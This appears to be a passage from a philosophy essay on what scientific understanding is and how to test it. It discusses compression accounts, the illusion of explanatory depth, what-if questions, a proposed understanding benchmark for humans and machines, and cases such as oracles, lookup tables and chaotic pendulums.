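Wilkenfeld's account also allows the thing a person understands to be a theory, so understanding Newton's theory is separate from understanding gravity. Huygens's pendulum test shows that he understood the theory. Whether he understood gravity depends on how well he could use his representation of gravity itself.

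The two accounts refer to different contexts. De Regt and Dieks mean the context of the scientists who use the theory, while Wilkenfeld means the context of whoever is talking about those scientists. De Regt would look at the skills and interests of eighteenth-century chemists to find out whether they found the phlogiston theory intelligible. Wilkenfeld would also have to ask who wants to know before deciding whether those chemists understood burning, because a historian of dyeing and an engineer designing a furnace might reasonably disagree.

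This makes Wilkenfeld's standard easier to shift, but once we have settled what we want to know, whether the person can tell us is not up to us. If the firm decides that only simple curves matter for the internship, the student still has to get those curves right. This answers a critic who might suspect that anyone could pass or fail anyone else just by changing what they ask about.

Wilkenfeld also wants his account to apply to people and works of art, which de Regt and Dieks do not try to cover. On his view, understanding a person means having a representation of her that one can use to infer what she has done or will do. Søndergaard gives the example of a husband who reorganises the kitchen. If he expected his wife to be pleased and she was angry, he didn't understand her. He might have formed his expectation by imagining himself in her place, and it isn't clear that such imagining involves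 a theory, even a hidden one.

The account works well here because the wife's reaction shows whether he was right. It is harder to apply to artworks. Someone looking at Picasso's *The Old Guitarist*, which is nearly all blue, might imagine the same man in reds and yellows and judge that he would seem much less wretched. She could check this by recolouring a photograph of the painting. But when people say they understand a painting, they often mean that they see what it is about, and there may be no similar way to check that. So Wilkenfeld's account covers some of what people call understanding art, but perhaps not the part they care about most.

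### Understanding as compression

Wilkenfeld's 2019 account starts with his logic students, who after cramming for an exam could probably recite more facts about logic than he could. They might have memorised a proof of De Morgan's laws (two basic rules about "and", "or" and "not"), which takes 20 or 30 steps in the system he teaches. He hasn't memorised the proof, but he remembers some more basic facts and some general strategies, and can rebuild it from them when he needs it. Wilkenfeld proposes that understanding is having a small store of information and the ability to generate the rest from it. He calls this compression, after the way a computer stores a picture without recording every pixel.

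To measure how far someone has compressed some information, he borrows an idea from statistics called minimum description length. The total length of a description is

L(H) + L(D | H),

where H is a hypothesis about the pattern in some data D, L(H) is the number of symbols needed to state the hypothesis, and L(D | H) is the number needed to give the data once we have it. Take a timetable with a train every six minutes from five in the morning. The rule is very short, and it replaces a long list of times. If the 8:12 doesn't run, we can state the rule and add one exception. A rule that needed hundreds of exceptions would save nothing, and neither would a rule so complicated that it took as long to state as the timetable. The best description makes the sum of the two parts as small as possible.

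Wilkenfeld then defines understanding by comparison. In a given context, one person understands an object better than another to the extent that she can generate more information of the kind useful in that context from a shorter accurate description. She must also have some idea of which information is relevant. For example, his six-year-old daughter understands why he was late home when he tells her that a meeting ran long. His spouse understands his lateness better because she has been stuck in meetings herself and can work out what might have made this one run long and how he felt in it.

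An obvious objection is that a computer could compress a proof by spotting repeated strings of symbols, but storing it that way wouldn't help anyone understand it better. Wilkenfeld replies that his account is about what would let a person rebuild the proof, and people could hardly ever store a proof like that. He replies similarly about the Sheffer stroke, a single symbol that can replace "and", "or" and "not". A logic that uses only this symbol is very economical on paper, but most people would have to learn its proofs by rote. One of his fellow graduate students did this for an exam, and would have been lost if he had forgotten a single step.

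According to Wilkenfeld, someone who only knows which button starts a program that produces predictions does not understand much, because the representation and the process that generate them aren't hers. But a scientist whose computer has just frozen usually still understands what she was studying. She knows what kind of result to expect, the ability de Regt emphasises, and she remembers results from earlier calculations. So someone who runs a neural network on a changed photograph to find out what its output would have been shows little understanding by getting the answer.

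### Does compression replace manipulability?

Wilkenfeld intends his new account to replace the old one. He accepts that people who have compressed information about a proof can usually correct mistakes in it and adapt it to other logical systems. But he argues that these abilities are neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding.

They are not sufficient, he says, because someone might correct mistakes by rote. A person who slipped while writing out a proof could reproduce large parts of it from memory, using a procedure more complicated than the proof itself. As it stands, this case does not refute the 2013 account, which also includes applying the representation to similar cases. The argument succeeds if we suppose that the person has an extraordinary memory and has memorised the proofs for all the similar systems too. This person could then do everything the account requires, at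 least for the systems that matter in the context, but it would still seem wrong to say that they understand.

The argument that the abilities aren't necessary is weaker. Wilkenfeld describes a logician who would never make a mistake in the proof, and who would neither want nor be able to adapt it to other logics because he believes that classical logic is the only true one. He has compressed the proof, so he should count as understanding it. (Christoph Kelp attacks the same requirement with an all-knowing agent who never draws an inference.) But someone who never makes mistakes may still be able to correct one he is shown. He may also be able to reason about logics he rejects, just as Huygens thought attraction was absurd but could still work out what followed from it. If the logician had no idea how removing a rule would affect his proof, it is doubtful that he understands what that rule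 does in it.

It therefore seems better to explain manipulability by compression than to replace it with compression. Suppose the metro has 50 stations. A traveller who memorised a route between every pair of them would need 1,225 routes. If Central closed, every route that involved changing trains there would be useless, and she couldn't work out replacements from her list. A traveller who remembers the order of the stations on three lines, and where the lines cross, can work out all of these routes. Because her map is compressed, she only has to change one thing in it when Central closes, and she can then work out the new routes.

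Compression also helps people with new cases by keeping them from fitting old ones too closely. If the traveller timed her journey every day for a month, some of the delays would be due to chance. A rule that fitted all her times exactly might predict that the train is four minutes late on alternate Thursdays. She would do better to remember that the journey takes twenty minutes, give or take two. Wilkenfeld considers this the larger benefit of compression, and illustrates it with measurements that roughly follow a simple curve. A much more complicated curve fits them more closely but predicts future measurements less well.

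A description can be short and accurate and still be useless for answering what-if questions. Someone could compress years of weather records into the rule that storms tend to follow a falling barometer. The rule would help her decide when to take an umbrella, but she couldn't use it to work out whether a storm would still come if someone fixed the needle in place. Wilkenfeld's definition allows for this because it requires information that is useful in the context without specifying what kind. He does not insist that the information be causal. He thinks that in some contexts, the main part of understanding the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand is grasping its role in starting the First World War, which is a fact about its effects. Someone who wants to test understanding with what-if questions therefore needs a separate reason to think that the answers are the information that matters.

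## Why correct what-if answers are taken as evidence of understanding

People are bad at judging whether they understand how a device such as a zip works, so asking them is unreliable, even though it is the easiest way to find out. In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil published experiments in which most people thought they understood everyday devices much better than they did.

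### The illusion of explanatory depth

Rozenblit and Keil first taught participants to rate their understanding on a seven-point scale, using examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. *Understanding, fast and shallow*, a later study of the effect, reports that the participants then rated how well they understood the workings of 48 things, including zips and can openers. Next they wrote step-by-step explanations of four of them, linking the steps in a causal chain. They then tried to answer a question that required understanding the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation of it.

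After each stage the participants rated their initial knowledge again. *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding in Science* (Ylikoski, 2009) reports that the ratings dropped strongly each time, and that the participants were often shocked by their own ignorance. They were much better at judging how well they knew facts such as national capitals, the plots of films, or procedures such as cooking pasta. Psychologists call the effect the illusion of explanatory depth, and have since found it in experts and children.

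Keil suggests several causes. When a bicycle is in front of us, we can see how the pedals connect to the wheel, and we mistake what we could learn by looking at it for something we already know. We also confuse levels of explanation, so someone who learns what a car's brakes do may get a rush of insight and assume she also knows how the brake lines and pads work. We have trouble checking our own explanations because it is hard to tell when one is complete, and we rarely have to give one. The question "How does this work?" adds to the confusion because it has two meanings. In an example from *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing*, someone who asks it while pairing a phone with a Bluetooth speaker wants instructions, not an explanation of short-range radio waves.

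Ylikoski concludes that the feeling of understanding is a poor guide to how much we understand. De Regt had already distinguished the feeling from understanding itself, and the experiments show that the feeling tends to make us overestimate how much we understand. Ylikoski still thinks the feeling is useful, since it signals when we know enough to stop looking, and the pleasure of satisfying curiosity helps to motivate research. J. D. Trout argued, more drastically, that human overconfidence should lead us to give up the notion of understanding altogether. But the unreliability of the feeling only gives us a reason to find another way of measuring understanding.

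Ylikoski also suspects that scientists suffer from the illusion. Journals give them detailed guidelines for presenting data and methods but none for presenting explanations, and a scientist working on an open problem has no expert's answer to compare with her own. He does not claim to have tested these points. Keil (2010), in *The Feasibility of Folk Science*, also mentions recent views that scientists may not be so different from laypeople. Heck (2026), in *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*, recommends formal modelling as one way for scientists to detect the illusion in themselves. This seems sensible, because a formal model commits its author to definite answers about what would happen in cases she hasn't yet considered.

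Asking people to write an explanation lowers their confidence, but it doesn't measure their understanding very well. *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers et al., 2023) found that explaining an unrelated phenomenon also exposes the illusion of explanatory depth. So a person may lower her rating of how well she understands zips after struggling to explain something unrelated. If her rating falls from 5 to 3, we know she is less confident, but not that 3 is correct. To find out how much she understands, we need questions with right and wrong answers.

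### The argument for using what-if questions

According to Ylikoski, people who understand something may be able to control it, for example by repairing it when it fails. If they can't intervene on it, as an astronomer can't on a star, they may still be able to anticipate its behaviour. In science, they must also be able to explain it to others. He holds that many of the inferences behind these abilities are counterfactual.

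Eline de Jong and Sebastian De Haro make the connection explicit in *A Contextual Approach to Technological Understanding and Its Assessment*. They rely heavily on Barman, Caron and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Benchmark for Scientific Understanding in Humans and Machines*, a paper that de Regt co-wrote. In outline, their argument is:

1. Understanding a phenomenon scientifically requires the ability to use a theory properly to explain it.
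2. Using a theory properly to explain something requires drawing correct counterfactual inferences.
3. What-if questions reveal whether someone can draw these inferences.
4. We can therefore test for understanding by asking what-if questions.

For example, someone who understands how objects move knows when Newton's laws apply and can use them to work out how an object would move if the forces on it were different. Premise 1 comes from de Regt. Premise 2 is most plausible for causal explanations.

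The first two premises make the ability to answer what-if questions a requirement for understanding. They imply that someone who can't answer such questions lacks understanding, allowing for nerves and badly worded questions. They don't imply that someone who answers correctly has it, just as a fire requires oxygen but a room full of oxygen need not be on fire. In De Regt's own test of intelligibility, by contrast, only a pass is informative.

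To treat a pass as evidence we need another premise:

5. People who lack understanding seldom give correct answers to a wide range of unfamiliar what-if questions.

Barman and colleagues assert something stronger, namely that nobody can work out such scenarios adequately without understanding. The weaker premise is easier to defend and is all that a test needs. How strong the evidence is depends on the ratio

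P(pass | U) / P(pass | not U),

where U means that the person understands, and P(pass | U) is the probability that she passes if she does. To get the odds that she understands after she has passed, we multiply the odds beforehand by this ratio.

Suppose we describe ten changes to a gas and ask someone whether each would make the pressure rise, fall or stay the same. A person guessing at random will get all ten right about once in 59,000 attempts. If a person who understands gases gets all ten right half the time, and guessing is the only alternative to understanding, a perfect score multiplies the odds that the person understands by nearly 30,000. But a student who has memorised the ten answers will get a perfect score every time. If memorisation is the only alternative, a perfect score halves the odds of understanding, which is slight evidence for memorisation. So whether a perfect score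 is strong evidence of understanding depends on whether the person could have seen the questions before.

### Evidence of understanding, or understanding itself?

The conclusion so far is only that correct what-if answers are evidence of understanding. De Jong and De Haro make a stronger claim when they turn from theories to technology. On their account, understanding in technology is the ability to achieve an aim by using a device. Someone who can say what would happen if she heated a frozen meal for longer in the microwave also knows how to heat it properly, so what-if questions often turn into how-to questions. They conclude that technological understanding "is not merely indicated by correct what-if inferences" but consists in them.

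What-if and how-to questions are connected, but the connection doesn't support such a strong conclusion. In a footnote, they say that knowing petrol will wreck a diesel engine isn't enough for technological understanding, which requires seeing *why* it would. But a driver who knows only that petrol would wreck her engine can correctly say what would happen if she filled up with it. They could reply that understanding consists in a wide range of correct answers, not just one, but she could presumably learn a hundred facts about her car in the same way.

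Barman and colleagues also seem to treat performance as more than evidence of understanding. They define understanding by the ability to perform certain tasks, although they write more cautiously at one point that it "is, or at least involves, an ability". Teachers use exams to find out what students understand, without inspecting their brains, and Barman and colleagues see no reason to treat machines differently. Luciano Floridi doubts that language models, programs trained to produce text, understand anything, because they don't reason as brains do. Barman and colleagues reply that different mechanisms might produce the same understanding. This is a fair reply to Floridi, but the point about exams shows only that behaviour is good evidence of understanding. Behaviour such as wincing is also good evidence of pain, even though the pain and the behaviour are different things.

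Ylikoski has a better argument for tying understanding to performance. Some philosophers think that understanding an engine involves having a mental model of it. Ylikoski accepts that such a model may cause people to perform well, but points out that we judge whether the model is correct by how they perform. If someone supposedly had a perfect mental model of an engine but got every question about engines wrong, we wouldn't say she understood them. This makes it hard to believe that someone could understand engines without being able to answer any questions about them correctly. It doesn't show that everyone who can answer correctly understands, since a person might get her answers from a source she can't follow.

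### Grimm and Hills on grasping

Philosophers often say that someone who understands "grasps" or "sees" how things fit together. Grimm's account of this grasping, in *Understanding as an Epistemic Goal* (2005), supports premise 2. He begins with why people ask why-questions. If a clock runs slow, we want an explanation because we think it might have kept good time. We want to know what the difference between the two possibilities depends on. We could simply believe a clockmaker who told us, but to grasp it, according to Grimm, we must be able to anticipate how a change in one thing would lead to a change in the other.

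In his later work, Grimm describes a map of what depends on what. A map of a pendulum would have arrows to the period, the time it takes to swing out and back, from the length of the string and the strength of gravity, but not from the weight of the bob. Grimm calls such a map "mobile" because its entries can vary, and argues that the mind that takes it in must be mobile too. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks the special abilities involved in understanding come from the nature of what we understand. If the world contains dependences, and a dependence is just a fact about what would change with what, then someone who can't anticipate any changes hasn't taken in the dependence.

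Grimm admits that grasping can go badly wrong, since conspiracy theorists and astrologers also seem to "see" how things connect. He argues that our capacity to grasp is only conditionally reliable, meaning that it leads us to real dependences if our background beliefs are good enough. An astrologer might tell you without hesitation how your character would have differed if you had been born a month later. Her fluency isn't evidence that she understands character, so whoever sets the test has to know which answers are correct.

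Hills's idea of control over the connection between a reason and a conclusion applies to more than causal connections. Someone who sees why the needs of the very poor give us a duty to help them can work out that she has no such duty to a millionaire. She doesn't need an intervention to find this out, because the connection is moral. She is still answering a what-if question, but Woodward's account of interventions doesn't tell us how to check her answer.

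Hills also argues that abilities are hard to pass on by telling people things. A teacher can explain how type 2 diabetes works and find that some of her students still don't see it. Grimm disagrees, at least about easy cases. If I ask why you are late and you say "traffic", you seem to have passed on your understanding as directly as you would a train time. He says it depends on whether the listener already has the right concepts. Hu, who proposed the repair of Hempel discussed earlier, argues that knowing something's cause brings at least a low degree of understanding, and that people can pass this much on by telling. On any of these views, how much an explanation conveys depends on who receives it, so we can't tell how much someone has understood just by reading the explanation she was given.

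### Is the ability anything special?

Emily Sullivan and Kareem Khalifa think these philosophers make too much of the abilities involved. Sullivan points out that ordinary knowledge requires ability too. A driver who sees a red traffic light knows it is red only if she would also have got the colour right had it been different. Khalifa calls the abilities that go with understanding "especially unspecial" and thinks scientists already exercise them whenever they test rival explanations and keep the ones that survive.

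Sullivan's driver can do less than someone who answers what-if questions. If the light changed, she would notice and change her mind, but she needn't know what makes it change. An engineer who looks after the junction can work out in advance what the light would do if the sensor under the road failed.

Sullivan could answer that the engineer knows more, including the proposition that if the sensor failed, the light would stay red. The engineer's ability to answer questions she has never considered may also count as knowledge, since a child who knows arithmetic can do new sums, and we are happy to call that knowledge. So Sullivan and Khalifa may well be right that understanding is a kind of knowledge. Grimm thinks so too, even though he emphasises the ability to anticipate changes.

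Right answers to what-if questions are still evidence that someone knows the correct explanation of how the junction works, because a person who knows it well can normally use it to answer them. Ylikoski says that understanding consists of knowledge about what depends on what, and that this knowledge gives people the ability to make correct inferences. On that view, we test the ability in order to learn about the knowledge behind it, much as we might ask a taxi driver for a route to find out how well she knows the city.

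### A measure, and a pendulum

Kuorikoski and Ylikoski's "natural measure" of understanding is the range and precision of someone's correct what-if inferences. Ylikoski had proposed something similar in 2009, but only when other things are equal. He added that they are not always equal, and he refused to equate how much someone understands with her ability to predict.

Suppose Ben has memorised the periods of five pendulums:

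| Length (metres) | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Period (seconds) | 1.0 | 1.4 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 2.8 |

Asha has learned instead that, for small swings,

T = 2π√(L/g),

where T is the period, L the length and g the acceleration due to gravity.

Asha and Ben can both say that replacing a one-metre pendulum with a half-metre one would reduce the period from 2.0 seconds to 1.4, though Ben will probably answer first. But Ben can't give the period of a four-metre pendulum, because it isn't on his list. Asha can work out that it would be four seconds, because the period depends on the square root of the length, so quadrupling the length doubles the period. She can also work out that on the Moon, where gravity is about a sixth as strong, the one-metre pendulum's period would be √6 (about 2.45) times as long, or almost five seconds. And she can say that a heavier bob would make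 no difference, because its weight doesn't appear in the formula.

If Ben studied his list, he might notice that the period doubles when the length quadruples, as it does from 0.25 metres to 1 metre and from 0.5 metres to 2. He could then work out the period of the four-metre pendulum from the numbers he already has. He rightly gets credit for this under the measure. He still couldn't say what a pendulum's period would be on the Moon, because all five of his periods are for pendulums on Earth.

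Asha can't answer every what-if question correctly either. If she replaced the string with a rigid rod and released the bob with the rod horizontal, the period would be about 18 per cent longer than her formula predicts. Someone who knew this would understand pendulums better than she does, even if they both used the same formula for small swings.

We can easily rank Asha above Ben because she can answer every question he can, just as precisely, and others as well. Other comparisons are harder. A clockmaker may be able to say how many seconds a day a clock will lose when a warm room lengthens its metal pendulum, but have no idea how the clock would run on the Moon. A physics student may know that both changes would slow the clock, but not by how much. The clockmaker is more precise and the student has the wider range, so we can't rank them without deciding how much precision and range matter.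 Counting correct answers won't help, since Asha can use her formula to answer infinitely many questions about length alone.

Some of these comparisons are easier once we decide what each person needs to do. If we are hiring someone to look after clocks, the clockmaker's answers matter more than the student's. De Jong and De Haro distinguish people who operate a device, people who design it and people who think of new uses for it. A crane driver has to know how the weather and the angle of the slings would affect a lift. An engineer designing a measuring instrument has to know how replacing its red laser with a blue one would affect its accuracy. Someone considering new uses for a technology should be able to say whether it would still be suitable if the aim changed.

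### The 2024 benchmark proposal

Barman and colleagues propose turning the measure into a standard test, or benchmark, that both people and machines could take. They divide understanding into three levels. At the first, someone has enough relevant information about a phenomenon. At the second she can explain it, and at the third she can work out how it would be different under other circumstances. What-questions test the first level and why-questions the second. For the third they use what they call w-questions, which are what-if questions about both past and future. For pendulums, the questions might be:

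| Kind of question | Example |
|---|---|
| What | What is the period of a one-metre pendulum? |
| Why, about a single fact | Why does this pendulum take two seconds to swing out and back? |
| Why, contrasting two cases | Why does this pendulum swing more slowly than that one? |
| Why, about a resemblance | Why do these two pendulums have the same period although one has a heavier bob? |
| What if, changing a value in the model | What would happen to the period if the string were four times as long? |
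| What if, changing something outside the model | What would happen if the string broke? |

Ben can answer the first question, and could attempt the contrasting question by pointing out that one pendulum is longer. Asha's formula helps with every question except the last. To answer the last one, she has to notice that the formula no longer applies, which is part of knowing how to use it.

A reviewer suggested to Barman and colleagues that answering what-if questions is enough for understanding, which would make the other two kinds of question unnecessary. They reply that a test with only what-if questions would give zero both to someone who can explain a few things about pendulums and to someone who knows nothing about them. They also assume that anybody who can answer what-if questions can answer why-questions. This is less obvious, because a person could learn from a table how long pendulums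 take to swing on the Moon and be unable to say why they take longer there.

Each person's score depends on how many questions she answers correctly, and some questions count for more than others. Barman and colleagues don't specify the weights or the score that counts as sufficient. They want experts in each field to write varied questions in several formats and to keep the answers off the internet, because a machine that can look up an answer, or has already seen it, doesn't have to work it out. For language models, they also recommend running the test several times, and they warn that the wording of a question can affect the result. They describe a framework and call on scientists to write the tests, which together would form a Scientific Understanding Benchmark. According to the notes for a November 2025 episode of the podcast Brain Inspired, de Regt and his colleagues have begun to work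 on whether such a benchmark is possible.

If a machine answers a w-question that no scientist can, Barman and colleagues suggest recording its answer and marking it once researchers have settled the matter. A machine that turned out to be right about many such questions might have understood something that people hadn't. At the least, it couldn't have found the answers in a textbook.

They also use the test to measure how well a teacher passes understanding on. Krenn and his colleagues had proposed that a machine understands a theory if it can explain it to a human student so well that a referee, questioning each of them separately, can't tell their explanations apart. Barman and colleagues object that a teacher who understands perfectly would fail this test if the student were slow, and that a teacher and student who are equally confused might pass. They would instead test the student before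 and after the lesson, and test the teacher separately. The second student test should cover the same material with different questions. Otherwise a student could improve just by remembering the answers, as Ben did with his five periods. It would also help to give both tests to students who had no lesson, since some people improve through practice alone.

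## Prediction without understanding, and understanding without prediction

New questions expose a student who has only memorised the old answers, but they would not expose someone who could consult a source that is right about everything. Krenn and colleagues imagine an oracle that correctly predicts the result of every particle physics experiment, the products of every chemical reaction and the function of every protein, but explains none of its predictions. A chemist with access to it could answer any what-if question about chemistry, including ones nobody had thought of. If she still didn't understand chemistry, correct what-if answers are not enough for understanding.

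### The oracle

The chemist can't work out any of the answers herself and only passes on the oracle's. The simplest way to reveal this is to take the oracle away. Asking her for reasons would also work, because the oracle doesn't supply any. Asking stranger questions wouldn't, since the oracle is right about those too.

Mathematicians have faced a milder version of this problem. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that any map can be coloured with four colours so that neighbouring countries differ, but needed a computer to check a large number of cases. *The Mark of Understanding* (Delarivière and Van Kerkhove, 2021) quotes the mathematician Frank Bonsall, who complained that we cannot gain a personal understanding of a proof if "part of the argument is hidden away in a box". Someone can be certain the theorem is true and still share his complaint.

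Krenn and colleagues' real-life example of an oracle is AlphaFold, a program that predicts a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence. In 2022 they thought that AlphaFold did not directly provide new understanding in de Regt and Dieks's sense, although it might help scientists gain some. They took the same view of an imaginary discovery of the best possible battery material. Chemists would have understood something new only if they could apply the principles behind the material elsewhere without computing everything again.

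An oracle could still greatly help people who want to understand. In *A panel discussion on AI for science*, the theorist David Srolovitz says he used to consider AI anti-scientific because it often gave answers without understanding. He changed his mind when he saw that many trustworthy answers together can show scientists where to look, much as a simulation lets a theorist see the answer before developing a theory. *How should the advancement of large language models affect the practice* accepts that prediction alone might satisfy an engineer, but argues that basic science should keep human understanding as a goal.

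The oracle's perfect record doesn't show whether the oracle itself understands chemistry. It might work out each prediction from a theory it can't tell us, or it might just look the prediction up.

### The lookup table

Suppose we open the oracle and find a table that lists every possible question next to the correct answer. In 1981, the philosopher Ned Block described a similar machine that stored every sensible conversation of a certain length. He used it to argue that a machine could converse like a person without being intelligent. The table seems to lack understanding because nothing in it connects one answer with another, so changing one entry would leave all the others the same.

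*How a Minimal Learning Agent can Infer the Existence of Unobserved Variables* contrasts two simple programs that predict the results of experiments on objects. One memorises which prediction earned a reward for each object in each experiment. The other infers that the objects differ in a hidden property, which we would call mass, and that this property affects more than one experiment. After a momentum experiment shows that an object has high mass, the second program can predict that the object will give a high reading on a scale. The paper credits only the second program with a genuine understanding of its environment.

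A new combination of object and experiment would expose the program that memorises, but not a complete table, which has an entry for every combination. Asking for reasons needn't expose the table either, since it could also contain reasons and replies to follow-up questions.

Limiting memory works better, because a table of everything a machine would do can be too large to store. A machine with n on/off switches has 2ⁿ possible settings. With 20 switches, that is about a million, and the table would fit on a phone. With 300, it is about 2 × 10⁹⁰, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Anyone who reliably predicts what the larger machine would do on randomly chosen settings must therefore be using something much shorter than a table, such as knowledge of which switches control which lights. Wilkenfeld now identifies this sort of compression with understanding.

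A neural network takes up far less space than a table of all its possible inputs and outputs, but it may still rely on a pattern that breaks down when conditions change. A tester therefore needs both to limit the system's memory and to ask about new kinds of change.

### The practised operator

A skipper has docked the same ferry for thirty years. When she reverses, the stern always swings to the left, and she uses this to bring the boat neatly against the quay. She can do it in a crosswind or with a full load, but she has no idea why the stern swings. (The turning propeller pushes it sideways as well as backwards.)

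Unlike the chemist, the skipper needs no outside help, and she hasn't memorised a list. She can answer many what-if questions, such as what would happen if she reversed harder. But she doesn't know the mechanism, and a change to it would reveal this. If the boatyard fitted a propeller that turned the other way, the stern would swing to the right. A marine engineer could predict this, but the skipper would find out only when it happened.

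Asking the skipper for reasons would also show that she lacks understanding, but it is a less reliable test. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hills lists six abilities that people need in order to understand why something is so, including the ability to explain it in their own words. Our skipper fails this requirement, as she should. But another skipper might picture the propeller pushing the stern sideways and be very bad at describing it. She would correctly predict the effect of the new propeller but fail when asked for reasons.

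In *A New Account of Pragmatic Understanding*, Stuart gives the example of experts who can spot tumours in X-rays. He thinks they understand something about X-rays even if they don't grasp the details of any method. He also cites a four-year study in which ecologists often developed their skills before anyone had made the corresponding methods explicit.

So the skipper understands how to handle her ferry, but has very little understanding of why it behaves as it does. Sullivan supports this distinction in *Understanding not know how* (2018), where she argues that the abilities involved in understanding why are not the practical abilities of someone who knows how to do something.

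### What a machine would have to do

Krenn and colleagues asked dozens of scientists how computers had helped them understand something new, and used de Regt and Dieks's criteria to decide what counted as understanding. They chose these criteria because they could apply them by looking at what scientists can do with a new idea, without inspecting the method that led to it.

They distinguish three roles for a computer. It can be a microscope that shows scientists what no experiment can yet show, such as how the sugars on the coronavirus's spike protein behave when the spike is open or closed. It can also be a source of inspiration. Chemists who used computers to study ammonia under high pressure found that it formed alternating layers of NH₂ and NH₄ instead of packing densely as NH₃. They recognised this as spontaneous ionisation, which was familiar from acid-base chemistry. Chemists can now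 apply the idea to matter under high pressure without running a simulation.

In both of these roles, people do the understanding. In the third, the machine itself understands something new. Krenn and colleagues had found no example of this by 2022, but they gave two conditions, either of which would be sufficient:

1. the machine can recognise the characteristic consequences of a theory qualitatively, without exact computations, and use them in a new context;
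2. the machine can transfer its understanding to a human expert.

The oracle as described only issues predictions, so it meets neither condition. But each condition is sufficient for understanding, not necessary, so failing both doesn't prove that the oracle understands nothing.

The first condition is hard to apply to a computer, which does everything by computing. Presumably the machine has to reach its answer without running the full calculation, as the physicist did with her heated gas. The second condition looks circular, because a machine can't transfer understanding it doesn't have. If we require only that people end up understanding, a good textbook would qualify. The test that Krenn and colleagues build on this condition is better, because a referee also questions the teacher, which rules out a textbook.

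Krenn and colleagues describe a program that solved an open problem about producing certain quantum states, and presented the core of the solution so clearly that physicists could apply it elsewhere. They still don't credit the program with understanding, because it did not explain the result in terms of quantum theory. The physicists gained understanding from the program's output, but that doesn't show that the program understood it.

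### The agent who knows everything

People may also be able to understand something without being able to work out what would happen if it changed. In *Understanding Phenomena*, Kelp (2015) imagines an agent who knows everything, including which conclusions follow from which premises, but can't draw inferences or make predictions. He doesn't need to, since he already knows all the results. Kelp finds it plausible that someone who knows everything understands everything. If so, understanding can't require an ability to manipulate representations.

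Kelp uses the term "manipulationists" for people who think it does require this, such as Wilkenfeld and de Regt. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that manipulationists can deny that knowing everything entails understanding everything. They already doubt that anyone can understand a thing just by knowing propositions about it, so they have no reason to make an exception for someone who knows all of them. This reply is fair, but it doesn't resolve the disagreement.

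Another of Kelp's own cases provides a better reply. Four people, each speaking a different language, tell someone that a liquid turned some litmus paper red, that only acids do this, that the liquid was an acid, and that this is why the paper changed colour. He knows all four languages but hasn't yet put the statements together. Kelp thinks he understands little about what happened, and that more facts wouldn't help if he learned them in the same way. Full understanding therefore requires well-connected knowledge, in which a person bases some beliefs on others in a way that reflects how the facts support and explain one another.

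Kelp assumes that the passive agent's knowledge is well connected. But people usually connect their beliefs by drawing inferences, which this agent can't do. We could suppose that he came into existence with every connection in place, but then it is no longer obvious that we are imagining someone who understands without being able to infer. He seems to have everything that lets other people infer, so it is puzzling that he can't.

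The agent is a problem for Wilkenfeld's 2013 definition, which requires people to be able to change their representations. But he already knows the answer to every what-if question, so he isn't an example of someone who understands a system without knowing what would happen if it were different.

Some people understand a subject but can't show it. Wilkenfeld points out that universities make allowances for dyslexic students because these students can't always do the tasks we expect of people who understand the material. There may not always be another task that would reveal their understanding. On Kelp's account, a person understands something if she knows enough about it that she would succeed at the relevant task, given suitable conditions and any other skills she needed. So if a student can't read the questions on a test, someone should read them aloud to her before we draw any conclusion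 from her answers.

Kelp uses the same clause to say that his passive agent understands everything, since the agent would succeed if he had the necessary skills. A manipulationist can object that the test is meant to measure the ability to see what follows from what, whereas reading is a separate skill that the test happens to require.

### Known laws and unpredictable systems

If we hang a second pendulum from the bob of the first, the pair obeys Newton's laws just as a single pendulum does. But when we release it from high up, nobody can predict for long what it will do. The system is chaotic, which means that tiny differences at the start soon grow into large ones. While an error is small, it grows roughly as

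e(t) = e₀ × 2^(t/d),

where e₀ is the error at the start, t is the time that has passed and d is the time the error takes to double. If it doubles every second, measuring the starting position a thousand times more accurately gives us only about ten more seconds of good prediction, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024.

Chaos also makes what-if questions harder to answer. In *When Counterfactual Reasoning Fails*, Aalaila, Großmann and colleagues (2025) simulated two chaotic systems, the Lorenz and Rössler models, with random disturbances and measurement errors. They asked how each system would have developed if one of its starting values had been 0.0001 greater. To answer, they estimated the disturbances from the observations, changed the starting value and ran the system forward again.

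In the Lorenz model, their answers drifted away from the correct course after around 500 time steps, even when they used the true equations and parameters. When they had to estimate the parameters, this happened after around 300 steps, and when they drew parameters from the whole range of plausible values, it happened after around 10. Yet they could still reconstruct what had actually happened accurately. In a model of population growth that isn't chaotic, they changed the starting value from 10 to 20, and with true or estimated parameters their answers stayed close to the correct course. (They calculated the correct course without random disturbances, so some of the drift may come from the disturbances rather than from any failure of reasoning.)

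A physicist who knows all about the double pendulum will do no better, and it would be strange to conclude that she doesn't understand it. De Regt and Dieks can reply that they only ask her to recognise characteristic consequences qualitatively. She can say that two almost identical releases will soon lead to very different motions, that neither bob will rise higher than the system's energy allows, and that the pendulum would have swung regularly if we had given it only a slight push. Aalaila and colleagues note that chaotic systems are unpredictable for some parameter values and entirely predictable for others. Someone who knows which values make the difference knows something about what would happen under changed conditions.

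So chaotic systems make precision a poor measure of understanding, but they don't show that people can understand without any counterfactual ability. Nobody can say where the lower bob of a double pendulum would have been after a minute if we had released it slightly higher, and anyone who answers that question confidently understands the system less well than the physicist does.

### Explaining what nobody could have predicted

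In 1959 Michael Scriven argued that scientists can explain past events satisfactorily even when nobody could have predicted them. His main example was evolution. Suppose a river changes course and floods a valley, and only the rodents that swim well survive. Afterwards a biologist can explain why the valley is full of good swimmers, but she couldn't have predicted this without predicting the flood. Scriven also used the example of paresis, a form of paralysis that only people with untreated syphilis develop. A doctor can explain a patient's paresis by his syphilis but couldn't have predicted it, because most people with untreated syphilis never develop paresis.

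Scriven was attacking Hempel's view that an adequate explanation could always have served as a prediction if someone had known it before the event. The work of scientists who study the past seems to support Scriven. Cleland finds in *Prediction & explanation in historical natural science* that these scientists rarely reject a hypothesis about a particular past event because a prediction failed, and often accept one without any successful predictions. The predictions they do make are usually too vague to be strong evidence for or against a hypothesis.

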